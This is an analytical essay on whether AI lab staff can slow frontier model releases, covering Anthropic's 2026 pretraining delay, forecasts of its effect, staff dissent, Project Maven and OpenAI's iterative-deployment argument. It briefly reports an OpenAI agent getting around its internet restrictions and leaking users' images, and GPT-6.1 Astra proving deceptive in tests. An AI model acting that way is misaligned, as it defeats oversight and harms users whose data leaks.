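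Amodei gave the details on 30 November, in a second essay that also proposed principles for AI legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still thought that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wanted the industry to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous period safely. Anthropic had taken several steps of its own:

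- **Pretraining.** It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to align the model better and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
- **General release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported.
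- **Staff.** It moved a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety.
- **Internal use.** As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable.

Amodei said Anthropic would postpone pretraining further if necessary, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut on 19 November. Anthropic could therefore better afford to wait than a company short of money.

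Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay was real. A LessWrong commenter replying to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on their later training. Another thought that an employee would expose such a public lie. Amodei did give a starting month from before the delay, which is more than most companies disclose, but outsiders have not seen the original schedule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged Anthropic's record mixed, with some choices that cost it money and others that fell short of its principles.

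A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own. They proposed capping how far AI could exceed human intelligence and raising the cap as confidence in safety methods grew. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluating its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

### Why a six-week delay may gain only a few days

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated how much Anthropic's measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reported a median estimate of only 2 to 3 days for the six-week pretraining delay, though he thought the group's model slightly underestimated the effect.

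The estimate is small because Anthropic kept doing research. Its staff could still use existing models to write code and test new training methods, and chips set aside for pretraining could run other experiments. Pretraining that begins in January can use whatever they learn in the meantime. The main loss is the extra help researchers would have had from the new model if it had arrived six weeks sooner.

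A simple calculation gives a result of the same size. Suppose the new model would make Anthropic's research 6 percent faster. If the model arrives 42 days late, the company loses 6 percent of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. The 6 percent is invented and the AI Futures model is far more elaborate, but the example shows how a long delay to one input can have a small effect on overall research progress. If Anthropic had stopped all its research for six weeks, it would have lost much closer to the full 42 days.

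The 14-day wait looks shorter but could matter more, because it would apply to one model after another. Lifland estimated that if Anthropic kept it up while AI increasingly automated AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

If each new model helps build the next, two 14-day waits can add up to a four-week delay. A fixed wait also takes up more of the schedule as progress speeds up. A 14-day wait would leave researchers without the newest model's help for a quarter of the time if a new model arrived every eight weeks, and for half the time if one arrived every four weeks. The real loss would be smaller because they could still use the previous model.

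| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Amodei suggested the longer wait as a possible legal requirement. Lifland's figures for that wait generously assume that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. All these estimates are medians of very wide ranges. The AI Futures Project favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, so it may be inclined to find a company's voluntary measures inadequate. However, Lifland called the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and praised it as practice.

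Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive. Both could be right, because Anthropic might lose customers by releasing its next model six weeks late, yet delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

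The delay could also make the model safer, even if it postponed the danger only slightly. Six weeks of better security might prevent a theft that would have given the model to someone much less careful. Lifland's figure of 2 to 3 days does not include that benefit, which was one of Anthropic's two main reasons for the delay.

### What caused the slowdowns

The companies gave different reasons for slowing down at different times. The table leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September after poor test results.

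| Slowdown | Reported reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, summer | The July break-in | Two weeks promised for reinforcement learning |
| Anthropic pauses riskier reinforcement learning, summer | Its own three incidents | Several weeks, and longer for some of it |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its strongest models, September | A series of security incidents | Not disclosed |
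| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | A higher safety standard, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks |

Incidents explain the summer pauses best. Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI to stop training, and Mowshowitz was already writing about a partial halt the day after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared. The letter can hardly have caused a pause that had already begun, although employees may have demanded one privately in the preceding week. More incidents led to the September pause, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). In one, an OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions and caused a leak of users' images.

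Anthropic's November delay is harder to explain. Amodei denied that Anthropic was responding to an incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred. He wrote that the company had decided the next generation of models required better alignment and security "than we had at that time". Test results may have contributed to that decision, but he did not identify any.

Executives' own views clearly mattered, as Amodei has worked on AI risk since at least 2016. But a concern he had held for ten years cannot by itself explain why Anthropic delayed pretraining in November 2026 and not earlier. In June the company was still arguing against a lab pausing alone, though that position is compatible with postponing one stage of training by six weeks. Amodei may have changed his mind about timing because models were improving so quickly. OpenAI's pauses may also have made it easier for Anthropic to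 wait, as a LessWrong commenter suggested.

The clearest sign of staff pressure is in Anthropic's post of 1 September. The company noted that many employees and some senior leaders had signed a letter about pacing, and promised to say more within weeks about how it would contribute. Amodei's first essay followed that month. The letter seems to have influenced what Anthropic said in public, and perhaps what it did, but Amodei had signed it himself. He also believes that responsible practices attract recruits, so he had reason to consider what employees wanted even if none of them complained.

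The Axios article cannot have caused the pretraining delay, because Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the delay in the article. But the arguments that Mills described may have begun months earlier and could have affected the decision to delay.

Expected regulation probably contributed too, and the labs had already faced government restrictions. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls, and that government officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) called the recent incidents a "warning shot." By late November, power in Congress was about to change hands. Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as "a demonstration of our belief" in the principles he wanted legislators to adopt,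 so persuading them was part of the purpose.

These causes overlap because executives learn about most dangers from their staff. An engineer who reports that a model has escaped from a test is providing evidence, and if she adds that training should stop, she is also dissenting. An executive who then stops the training may not know whether the evidence or the dissent was decisive.

On the public evidence, incidents were the main cause of the summer pauses. The November delay looks more like a decision by leaders who were already worried, faced some political pressure, and had the support of many employees. Staff pressure may have made that decision easier or earlier, but nobody has shown that Anthropic would have begun pretraining on time without it.

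Internal records could help settle this. The most useful would be Anthropic's pretraining schedule from before July, the message first proposing the delay, and any test results or staff complaints it cited. Dissent would deserve much of the credit if safety staff proposed the delay and executives at first resisted, but little if executives proposed it before anyone had complained. It would also help to know whether the chips and data were ready in November, because if they weren't, the run could not have started on time and caution would not explain the delay.

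Comparing companies would also help. More than 250 employees of Google and Meta signed the letter on its first day. If those companies kept to their schedules while OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down after their own incidents, the incidents probably mattered more than the letter. The comparison would be imperfect, because a smaller share of staff signed at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic.

Anthropic said it would wait beyond January 2027 if necessary. If its staff object at that point that the new security is still inadequate, and the company has no new incident or law to respond to, its decision to start or wait will show much more clearly how much their objection counts.

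## The argument that insiders cannot slow a company, premise by premise

Few insiders are known to have delayed a frontier model against their leaders' wishes. Employees, former directors and researchers have suggested several reasons, which combine into one general argument:

1. A company can replace its dissenters or outvote them.
2. Most of its staff own shares that gain value when the company moves fast.
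3. A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals, so even frightened staff doubt that slowing down would help.
4. Leaders control the information that dissenters need.
5. People who fear AI disagree about what to do.

Therefore, dissent rarely changes deployment pace.

Each premise describes a separate obstacle, so the argument could still hold if one or two were false. The conclusion is also modest, since it allows that insiders occasionally succeed.

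### Replacing or outvoting the dissenters

OpenAI's history fits this premise well. The company dissolved its superalignment team and kept releasing models, and three of the four directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats within days. Google's staff have lost influence too, according to a former employee who resigned over a military contract in 2018. She said that layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

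*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gave a more hopeful account of 2013 to 2019. Belfield judged workers' bargaining power by how much they could harm an employer by refusing to agree, and how well they could withstand the harm to themselves. AI researchers did well on both counts. Companies struggled to replace them and could not operate with a skeleton crew, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. The paper opened with advice from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind that researchers should "vote with their feet", because they were in short supply.

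Later evidence gives this view some support. *No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) examined 71 incidents in which AI had harmed workers. Employers fixed the problem in 26 percent of them, but in six out of seven cases where workers with a strong position in the job market took action against software that managed them. Seven cases is a very small sample, and these workers were asking for fair treatment for themselves. In one case, hospital doctors protested against an algorithm that had given them almost none of the first COVID-19 vaccines. Correcting that mistake costs a hospital much less than postponing a flagship product costs an AI company.

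*The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2021), an earlier study by the same researchers, lists 25 collective actions over AI, including one that comes closer to a product delay. In June 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build an air gap, a security feature that would have helped the company win sensitive military contracts. Even a group this small has leverage if the next step depends on its members.

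Safety specialists are seldom in that position, but the engineers who run the training are. The premise therefore holds for most people who have resigned in protest so far. It would fail if enough of the engineers who build the models refused to work.

Employees' leverage may not last. Belfield expected a growing supply of graduates to weaken it, and automated AI research could weaken it faster, because losing researchers does less harm to a lab that needs fewer of them. Staff might then have the least power when they were most worried. A 2026 article in IPS Journal argued instead that the engineers who build generative AI are still expensive to train and hard to replace. But few American tech workers have an organisation that could use this advantage. Only 1.3 percent of workers in professional and technical services belong to a union. DeepMind's staff in Britain decided to form one in 2026,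 partly because of military uses of their work.

### Whether shares make staff want speed

The best evidence for this premise comes from November 2023, when a pending share sale gave OpenAI's staff a reason to want Altman back. Exit contracts later put the shares of departing critics at risk.

Two of the directors who lost that fight concluded that no company's self-governance could reliably withstand profit incentives. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) recalled joining the board "cautiously optimistic" that OpenAI could be a model for others. They argued that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, because a nonprofit with a public mission was in charge. Since OpenAI had failed, they argued, governments needed to regulate the whole industry. In another passage,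 quoted in Windows Central's *An ex-OpenAI board member says reports of psychological abuse*, they wrote that the departure of senior safety staff and Altman's return to the board "bode ill" for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance.

OpenAI may not have been the best example, however, because it depended on a single investor for its computers. A lab with its own data centres and directors whom the staff knew well might resist pressure better. Toner and McCauley also had a personal interest in blaming the system rather than their own handling of the dismissal.

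Still, their experience supports the premise in one important way. OpenAI's outside directors held no shares in the company, so they could not gain from a higher share price. They still lost to employees and investors who did hold shares and were motivated by profit.

Lawyers have noticed the same weakness in other companies that appoint people to guard a mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, summarises the usual complaint that founders, investors and "equity-paid employees" wear these guardians down until they do too little. It adds the opposite worry, that guardians who answer to nobody may do too much and damage the mission. This could explain why the people who designed Anthropic's governance let a large enough majority of investors fire its guardians. That rule gives Anthropic's investors a formal power that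 OpenAI's investors had to improvise.

But shares do not always reward speed. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares whose value grows by 50 percent a year. Delaying that growth by six weeks costs the engineer about $90,000, or 4.6 percent. If a serious accident would halve the value of the shares, the delay is worth it once it cuts the chance of such an accident by a little over nine percentage points. Six weeks of extra testing will not usually reduce the risk that much, so shares probably do favour speed in most cases. After a model has broken into another company, the delay may be worth it.

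Anthropic's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on 30 November 2026, the day the company announced its pretraining delay, according to Reuters figures that Parekh (2026) relayed in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought a six-week delay too short to matter. But staff who owned shares that morning did not lose money from the slowdown.

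The larger problem is that shares give their owners little reason to prevent harm to everyone else. An engineer whose wealth depends on the company's shares has a financial reason to avoid an embarrassing accident, but would lose no more on those shares in a disaster that destroyed the company than in a bankruptcy.

### What a company loses by slowing down alone

Many people who fear losing control of AI accept this premise, and *Pacing the Frontier*, which came from lab staff, accepts it too. In a comment included in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to leave unilaterally, and said the companies therefore had to coordinate to survive.

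A 2026 dispute over military contracts shows how quickly rivals can take work that one lab refuses. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". Nolan reported that OpenAI, xAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted similar terms. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered its contractors to stop using the company's products. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Its refusal lost it customers but did not keep AI out of classified military networks.

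How much a company loses by slowing down depends on its lead and on what its rivals do. Suppose a hypothetical American lab, Cedar, is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. Cedar delays its next advance by either six weeks or six months. The last column of the table shows how much later the delayed capability first appears at any company in the world.

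| Cedar's delay | Rivals' response | Lead over American rival | Lead over Chinese rival | Extra wait for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | None | 1.5 months | 7.5 months | Six weeks |
| Six weeks | American rival waits as long | 3 months | 7.5 months | Six weeks |
| Six weeks | Both wait as long | 3 months | 9 months | Six weeks |
| Six months | None | 3 months behind | 3 months | Three months |
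| Six months | American rival waits as long | 3 months | 3 months | Six months |
| Six months | Both wait as long | 3 months | 9 months | Six months |

If Cedar waits d months, its American rival a months and its Chinese rival c months, the world waits d, 3 + a or 9 + c months, whichever is shortest.

Cedar's staff would therefore be wrong to call a six-week delay pointless. It uses up half of Cedar's lead over its American rival, but Cedar is still first, so the world gets the full six weeks of delay. If Cedar delays six months and nobody else slows down, however, the American rival overtakes it after three months, and the remaining three months only put Cedar further behind. If the rival is also less careful, those last three months could make the world more dangerous.

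If the American rival slows down by the same amount, Cedar can wait up to nine months before the Chinese lab catches up. But if the rival uses Cedar's pause to get ahead and speeds up by two months, Cedar loses its lead with even a six-week delay, and the world gains only one month.

The example assumes that each lab advances independently, but labs learn from one another's published research and products, so a delay at Cedar would also slightly slow a rival that depends on copying it. The example also assumes that a delay postpones Cedar's capabilities by its full length, but Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay probably set its capabilities back by less than six weeks.

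Competitive pressure is a stronger objection to the long delays that many worried people want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment. Even a year is longer than the nine months that Cedar and its American rival could wait together. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

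There are some signs that rivals would respond. Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September 2026, and *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. But agreeing in public is much easier than waiting. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued against slowing down, and neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea that weekend. Amodei also acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory of the staff letter, mentioned antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves.

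### Who controls the information

Google's staff had trouble opposing its 2026 Pentagon contract because many did not know about it. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company never clearly announced that it was negotiating the deal or had signed it. An internal memo about responsible AI and military partnerships did not mention the agreement. According to the former employee who resigned in 2018, Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that year's protests.

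Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, did know about the negotiations and spent two months trying to stop them. He wrote in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026) that senior managers insisted Google would not give in, and that the company then quietly signed. Turner is a disappointed participant, but his account matches the researcher's on the secrecy.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff also had to rely on what others told them. Helen Toner later said people had told employees the company would collapse without Altman, Windows Central reported. Some who did not particularly want him back feared retaliation once his return looked likely.

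Nedzhvetskaya and Tan help explain why knowledge alone is often not enough. They divide how a harm is handled into three steps: somebody notices it, management decides what to do about it, and the company acts. Workers can notice a harm, but managers usually decide what to do. Workers who want a say in that decision may argue that the system harms them, that they built it, or that they know it better than anyone else. Safety dissenters mostly rely on their knowledge, as did 44 computer scientists, 14 of them from AT&T, who wrote to President Reagan in 1986 that the software for his missile defence plan would contain too many errors to be used responsibly.

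This kind of argument gives staff some protection from secrecy, because they produce much of the information themselves. OpenAI's leaders learned from their own researchers' tests that GPT-6.1 Astra was deceptive. Executives can hide a contract or a launch date from staff more easily than a model's faults from the people who measure them.

Secrets also leak. Google tried to keep its 2017 drone contract quiet by working through another company, ECS Federal, but reporters revealed it within six months. The Intercept (2018) then showed that executives who called it a $9 million contract expected it to bring in $250 million a year. So leaders can make dissent slower and harder to organise, but they cannot count on preventing it at a company with thousands of employees.

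### Disagreement among people who fear AI

People who oppose an AI company's actions often fear different things. The DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in 2026 because of the company's current military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her reasons with "speculative fears of an AI apocalypse". A colleague who fears losing control of a future model might support her resignation but make a different demand.

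Even people with the same fear disagree about what to do. Amodei wants companies to keep developing AI, but more slowly. Lifland wants them to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate with China, and resume only if the talks fail. Amodei favours a law that blocks models that reach dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards, whereas Lifland prefers one that limits the computing power companies use for AI research. One OpenAI employee who signed the staff letter wrote that he would fight to keep any slowdown from becoming permanent.

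These differences matter less if people ask for something specific. Employees can agree to hold back one model until a test is finished without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. *Pacing the Frontier* eventually drew 1,386 signatures, but it did so by not asking any company to change its schedule. It is harder to write a demand that would both delay a model and attract that much support.

Belfield thought AI researchers were unusually good at acting together because they went to the same conferences, shared their code freely and had similar ideas about professional responsibility. In a small British survey he cites, 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers. He also warned that a much larger workforce might be less united, because newcomers would not have spent years in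 the same small community. That warning looks reasonable now that OpenAI alone has thousands of employees.

### Recruits who choose the more careful company

Dario Amodei has a theory on which employees have more influence than these premises suggest. He calls it the Race to the Top, and its main mechanism depends on scarce talent:

1. A company adopts a responsible practice.
2. Some candidates turn down its rivals because of that practice.
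3. They tell the rivals why.
4. The rivals adopt the practice too, so that they can hire such people.

Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and that when people choose it because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that almost every time a few recruits have done this, those companies have become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

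The theory's response to the premise about replacing dissenters is that a company can ignore an employee who complains but cannot make a candidate accept a job. Candidates also risk little by explaining why they declined, because the company they rejected does not control their pay.

No release date is known to have moved for this reason. Amodei is describing his own company's success, and greater interest in a practice does not necessarily delay a launch. Rivals can easily copy a published safety policy, but they may lose customers if they delay a model by three months. A company may also take months to notice that it is losing good candidates, while it can launch a model within days of finishing the tests.

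The closest evidence on release dates suggests acceleration instead, since rumours of Anthropic's chatbot appear to have made OpenAI release ChatGPT sooner. Amodei accepts part of this objection, writing that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad bargain, because Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about how much recruits care about it. That might still do some good if it led rivals to adopt a useful practice. A more serious drawback is that if the most cautious candidates all choose Anthropic, fewer of them will be at its rivals to object to a dangerous launch.

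### Project Maven, where staff protest worked

Project Maven is evidence against the claim that insiders cannot change a company's decisions. In September 2017, Google signed an 18-month contract to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI. Reporters revealed it in March 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel it, and at least a dozen resigned, according to Fortune (2018). More than 700 academics also signed a letter against the contract.

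On 1 June 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract. The Washington Times (2018), citing Gizmodo, reported that she conceded the backlash had driven the decision. Few other cases have such clear evidence of cause, because the executive in charge acknowledged it. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) also describes the decision as a response to internal protest.

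Google did not give the protesters everything they wanted. They had asked it to cancel the contract, but it kept working on Maven until March 2019, and it did not promise in June 2018 to refuse all other military AI work. Even so, the staff made a large company give up business it wanted.

A model release differs from Maven in ways that make the same victory harder.

| | Project Maven | A frontier model release |
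|---|---|---|
| Cost of giving way | $9 million at first, with hopes of $250 million a year | Sales of the main product and part of the company's lead |
| Separability | Google could drop the contract and keep all its other products | Other products, and research on the next model, may depend on it |
| Rivals | Another company could do the work without making Google responsible for it | Another company's model may be just as dangerous |

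Google gave up little money, since even the hoped-for $250 million would have been well under 1 percent of its parent company's yearly revenue. A leading AI lab that holds back its best model gives up a much larger share of its income.

Separability also helped because the contract had an end date. Greene only had to decline to sign a new one, rather than break an agreement or withdraw a product. Belfield argues that Google's staff were defending the status quo, in which the company did little military work, and executives needed their cooperation to change it. At a frontier lab, regular releases are the status quo, so the dissenters are the ones asking for change.

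The most important difference is what the protesters wanted. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war", so they succeeded once Google left, even if a competitor took over the work. Someone who fears losing control of AI gains much less if a rival releases the same kind of model a month later. Competitive pressure therefore weakens objections based on danger to the world much more than objections to taking part.

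Google's staff tried again in 2026, with a different result. Close to 600 signed a letter against the new Pentagon contract, and the number later reached about a thousand. Management told staff that the company "proudly" worked with the military and would continue. This time Google could point to rivals that had accepted similar terms and to what had happened to Anthropic when it refused. The contract was also harder to separate from the rest of the business because it covered Gemini, the general-purpose model that Google sells to everyone else. Far fewer people signed than the first time, partly because some had not heard about the letter.

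OpenAI's staff did a little better over the company's Pentagon deal that year. Employees objected, at least one senior person resigned, and customers organised boycotts. Altman then apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The customers may have mattered as much as the employees. Belfield had argued that companies that sell to the public are easier to embarrass than those with a few large clients.

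Tech workers have protested contracts much more often than release dates. Of the 25 actions that Nedzhvetskaya and Tan collected for 2010 to 2020, ten were protests against particular contracts, and many of the rest were about pay or working conditions. Few, if any, asked a company to release a model later. The list ends before ChatGPT, so it cannot show how often such demands succeed. But it suggests that the successes of tech activism that researchers cite mostly involved different and easier demands.

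### Which premises the argument needs

The argument does not depend on the premise about shares. Google's parent company is so large that one military contract hardly affects its share price, yet Google's staff lost in 2026. The argument also does not depend on leaders controlling the information. Google released Bard even though the people who reviewed it knew its faults well.

The argument does depend on the premise that companies can replace or outvote dissenters, which is true only while the dissenters are few or do work that can wait. OpenAI's board could not replace the roughly nine-tenths of staff who threatened to quit in November 2023. The argument therefore also needs a reason why worried employees do not win over most of their colleagues, or at least the engineers the company cannot do without.

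Competitive pressure is reason enough for insiders not to push for a long delay. An engineer who expects a rival to overtake the company within three months has little reason to risk their job for a six-month pause. That would change if rivals agreed to wait and could check on one another, which is why so many worried employees want governments to get involved.

Competitive pressure is a weak reason to think insiders cannot delay a release by a few weeks, since a leading company can wait that long and still be first. For a delay that short, the argument has to rely on employees' shares and their disagreements to keep worried employees from acting together. A well-chosen demand could overcome both obstacles, because a six-week delay costs a shareholder fairly little, and people with very different fears can agree that a particular model needs more testing.

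All five premises also depend on the leaders wanting to move faster than the dissenters do. When a chief executive shares the staff's fears, as Amodei says he does, the staff may only need to persuade that one person that the next model is not ready, without having to outnumber or outlast anyone.

The argument is weakest if the engineers who train a specific model refuse to work on it until their company agrees to hold it back for a few weeks. No group of employees is known to have made this demand in public.

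## The case that leaders were right to overrule the dissenters

A company may be right to overrule its dissenters. If a reviewer demands three more months of tests on a model that turns out to be harmless, the tests find nothing and people wait longer for something useful. OpenAI's leaders have gone further and argued that releasing models early makes AI safer. If they are right, a company that gave in to every objection would know less about its own technology.

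### Learning from models in use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states this view most fully. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which it could prepare for only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. In that case, the company can make each system safer by learning from the one before, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

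Some of OpenAI's experience supports the idea that deployment reveals problems developers had not foreseen. After giving outsiders access to GPT-3 and other models for two years, the company reported that people often misused them in different ways from those it had feared most. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a new model also revealed failures that the company's tests had missed.

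But in the second case only OpenAI's own staff had the model, and the company could monitor it and cut off access. That supports releasing a model in small steps, but it does little to justify launching one to the public on a fixed date after about a week of tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment also works best when a company releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's new systems would always be so similar to the old ones. The company also needs time to learn from each release. If it takes four months to find and fix a model's main faults, and a new model comes out every two months, each model is released before the company has finished learning from the last.

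A more serious limit is that people have to notice a failure and be able to recover from it. A company can usually respond to fraud committed with a chatbot, but it may have no chance to respond to a model that escapes control. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* starts from the same uncertainty as OpenAI but reaches the opposite conclusion: if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that. OpenAI accepts part of this, writing that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits and that it might then keep the model in a secure setting or give it only to trusted users.

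### OpenAI's answers to its critics

Altman and Brockman made a shorter version of the case on 18 May 2024, the day after Jan Leike explained his resignation. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reprints their statement. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, called for international governance before such calls were popular, and kept improving GPT-4's behaviour using what it learned from deployment. They expected the future to be harder and did not yet know when OpenAI would reach its safety standard for later releases, but wrote that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They thought empirical understanding should help guide AGI's development, since nobody had a "proven playbook" for reaching it.

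This is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks OpenAI should not have released GPT-4, but Leike's complaint was different. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes him as wanting the company to spend much more of its effort "getting ready for the next generations of models". He also said his team had struggled to get computing power, which Altman and Brockman did not mention. Even if they were right about every release so far, they could still have been wrong to leave that team short of computing power.

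Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, answered Toner and McCauley's Economist article on 30 May. They cited WilmerHale's finding that the old board had not acted out of concern about safety or pace. Kachwala's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they had also found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. The old board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reports Taylor and Summers's reply that OpenAI had released it as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

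The new board members' experience of Altman is weak evidence about how he treated the previous directors, because a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has a strong reason to keep the new board informed. In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the psychologist Gary Marcus also accused them of attacking a straw man, the idea that an immediate safety problem had led to the firing.

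Their point about ChatGPT is stronger. The chat window added little to what the model could already do, so a reviewer who looked only at dangerous capabilities would have had little reason to block it. But the launch led Google to rush out Bard against its own reviewers' advice. Releasing a harmless model can still make the industry less careful, though hardly anyone expected ChatGPT to be so popular.

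### Money and influence

Safety research on frontier models is expensive because researchers need the models and the chips to run them. Altman testified in May 2026 that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money for safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. He was defending that structure in court, but OpenAI's early history supports his claim, since donations had fallen far short of what its research needed. OpenAI also found that basic safety research made its models considerably more useful commercially.

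More revenue helps safety research only if the researchers get some of it. If a lab's budget grew from $1 billion to $3 billion while the safety team's share fell from 20 percent to 2 percent, the team would have $60 million to spend instead of $200 million. OpenAI's superalignment team got far less computing power than the company had led it to expect. The rest of the new money mostly pays for stronger models, which need more safety research than the old ones did.

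Leaders can also argue that rivals and governments listen to the leading companies, so a careful lab that falls behind leaves others to set the standards. As some evidence, OpenAI writes that its Preparedness Framework helped inspire the safety commitments that 16 leading labs signed at a global summit. OpenAI's claim is plausible, although signing a voluntary commitment requires little of a company.

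This argument gives a lab a reason to keep up at every stage, so it can justify never slowing down. It is convincing only if the lab eventually gives up some of its lead out of caution. OpenAI and Anthropic did a little of this in 2026. When Amodei called for a slower pace that September, the heads of rival labs publicly agreed within a day. They would probably have paid less attention to a company in tenth place.

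### GPT-2 and the alarms that came to nothing

Executives who hear warnings before every launch can point to earlier warnings that proved unnecessary, and GPT-2 is the usual example. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 but withheld the full version because people might use it "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of creating hype and making its work harder to check, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the decision.

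OpenAI then released the model in four sizes over nine months. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Version | Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | February | 124 million | No score reported |
| Medium | May | 355 million | 6.07 |
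| Large | August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| Extra-large | November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Other researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But by November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", and other developers had released larger models. The largest version of GPT-2 was also only slightly more convincing than the one before it.

OpenAI later described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and linked it to the old expectation of a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, replied that none of the caution rested on that expectation, Nolan reported. He thought the staged release was an early case of iterative deployment. OpenAI's posts from the time support him. In August 2019 it wrote that its partners' findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan for the largest one.

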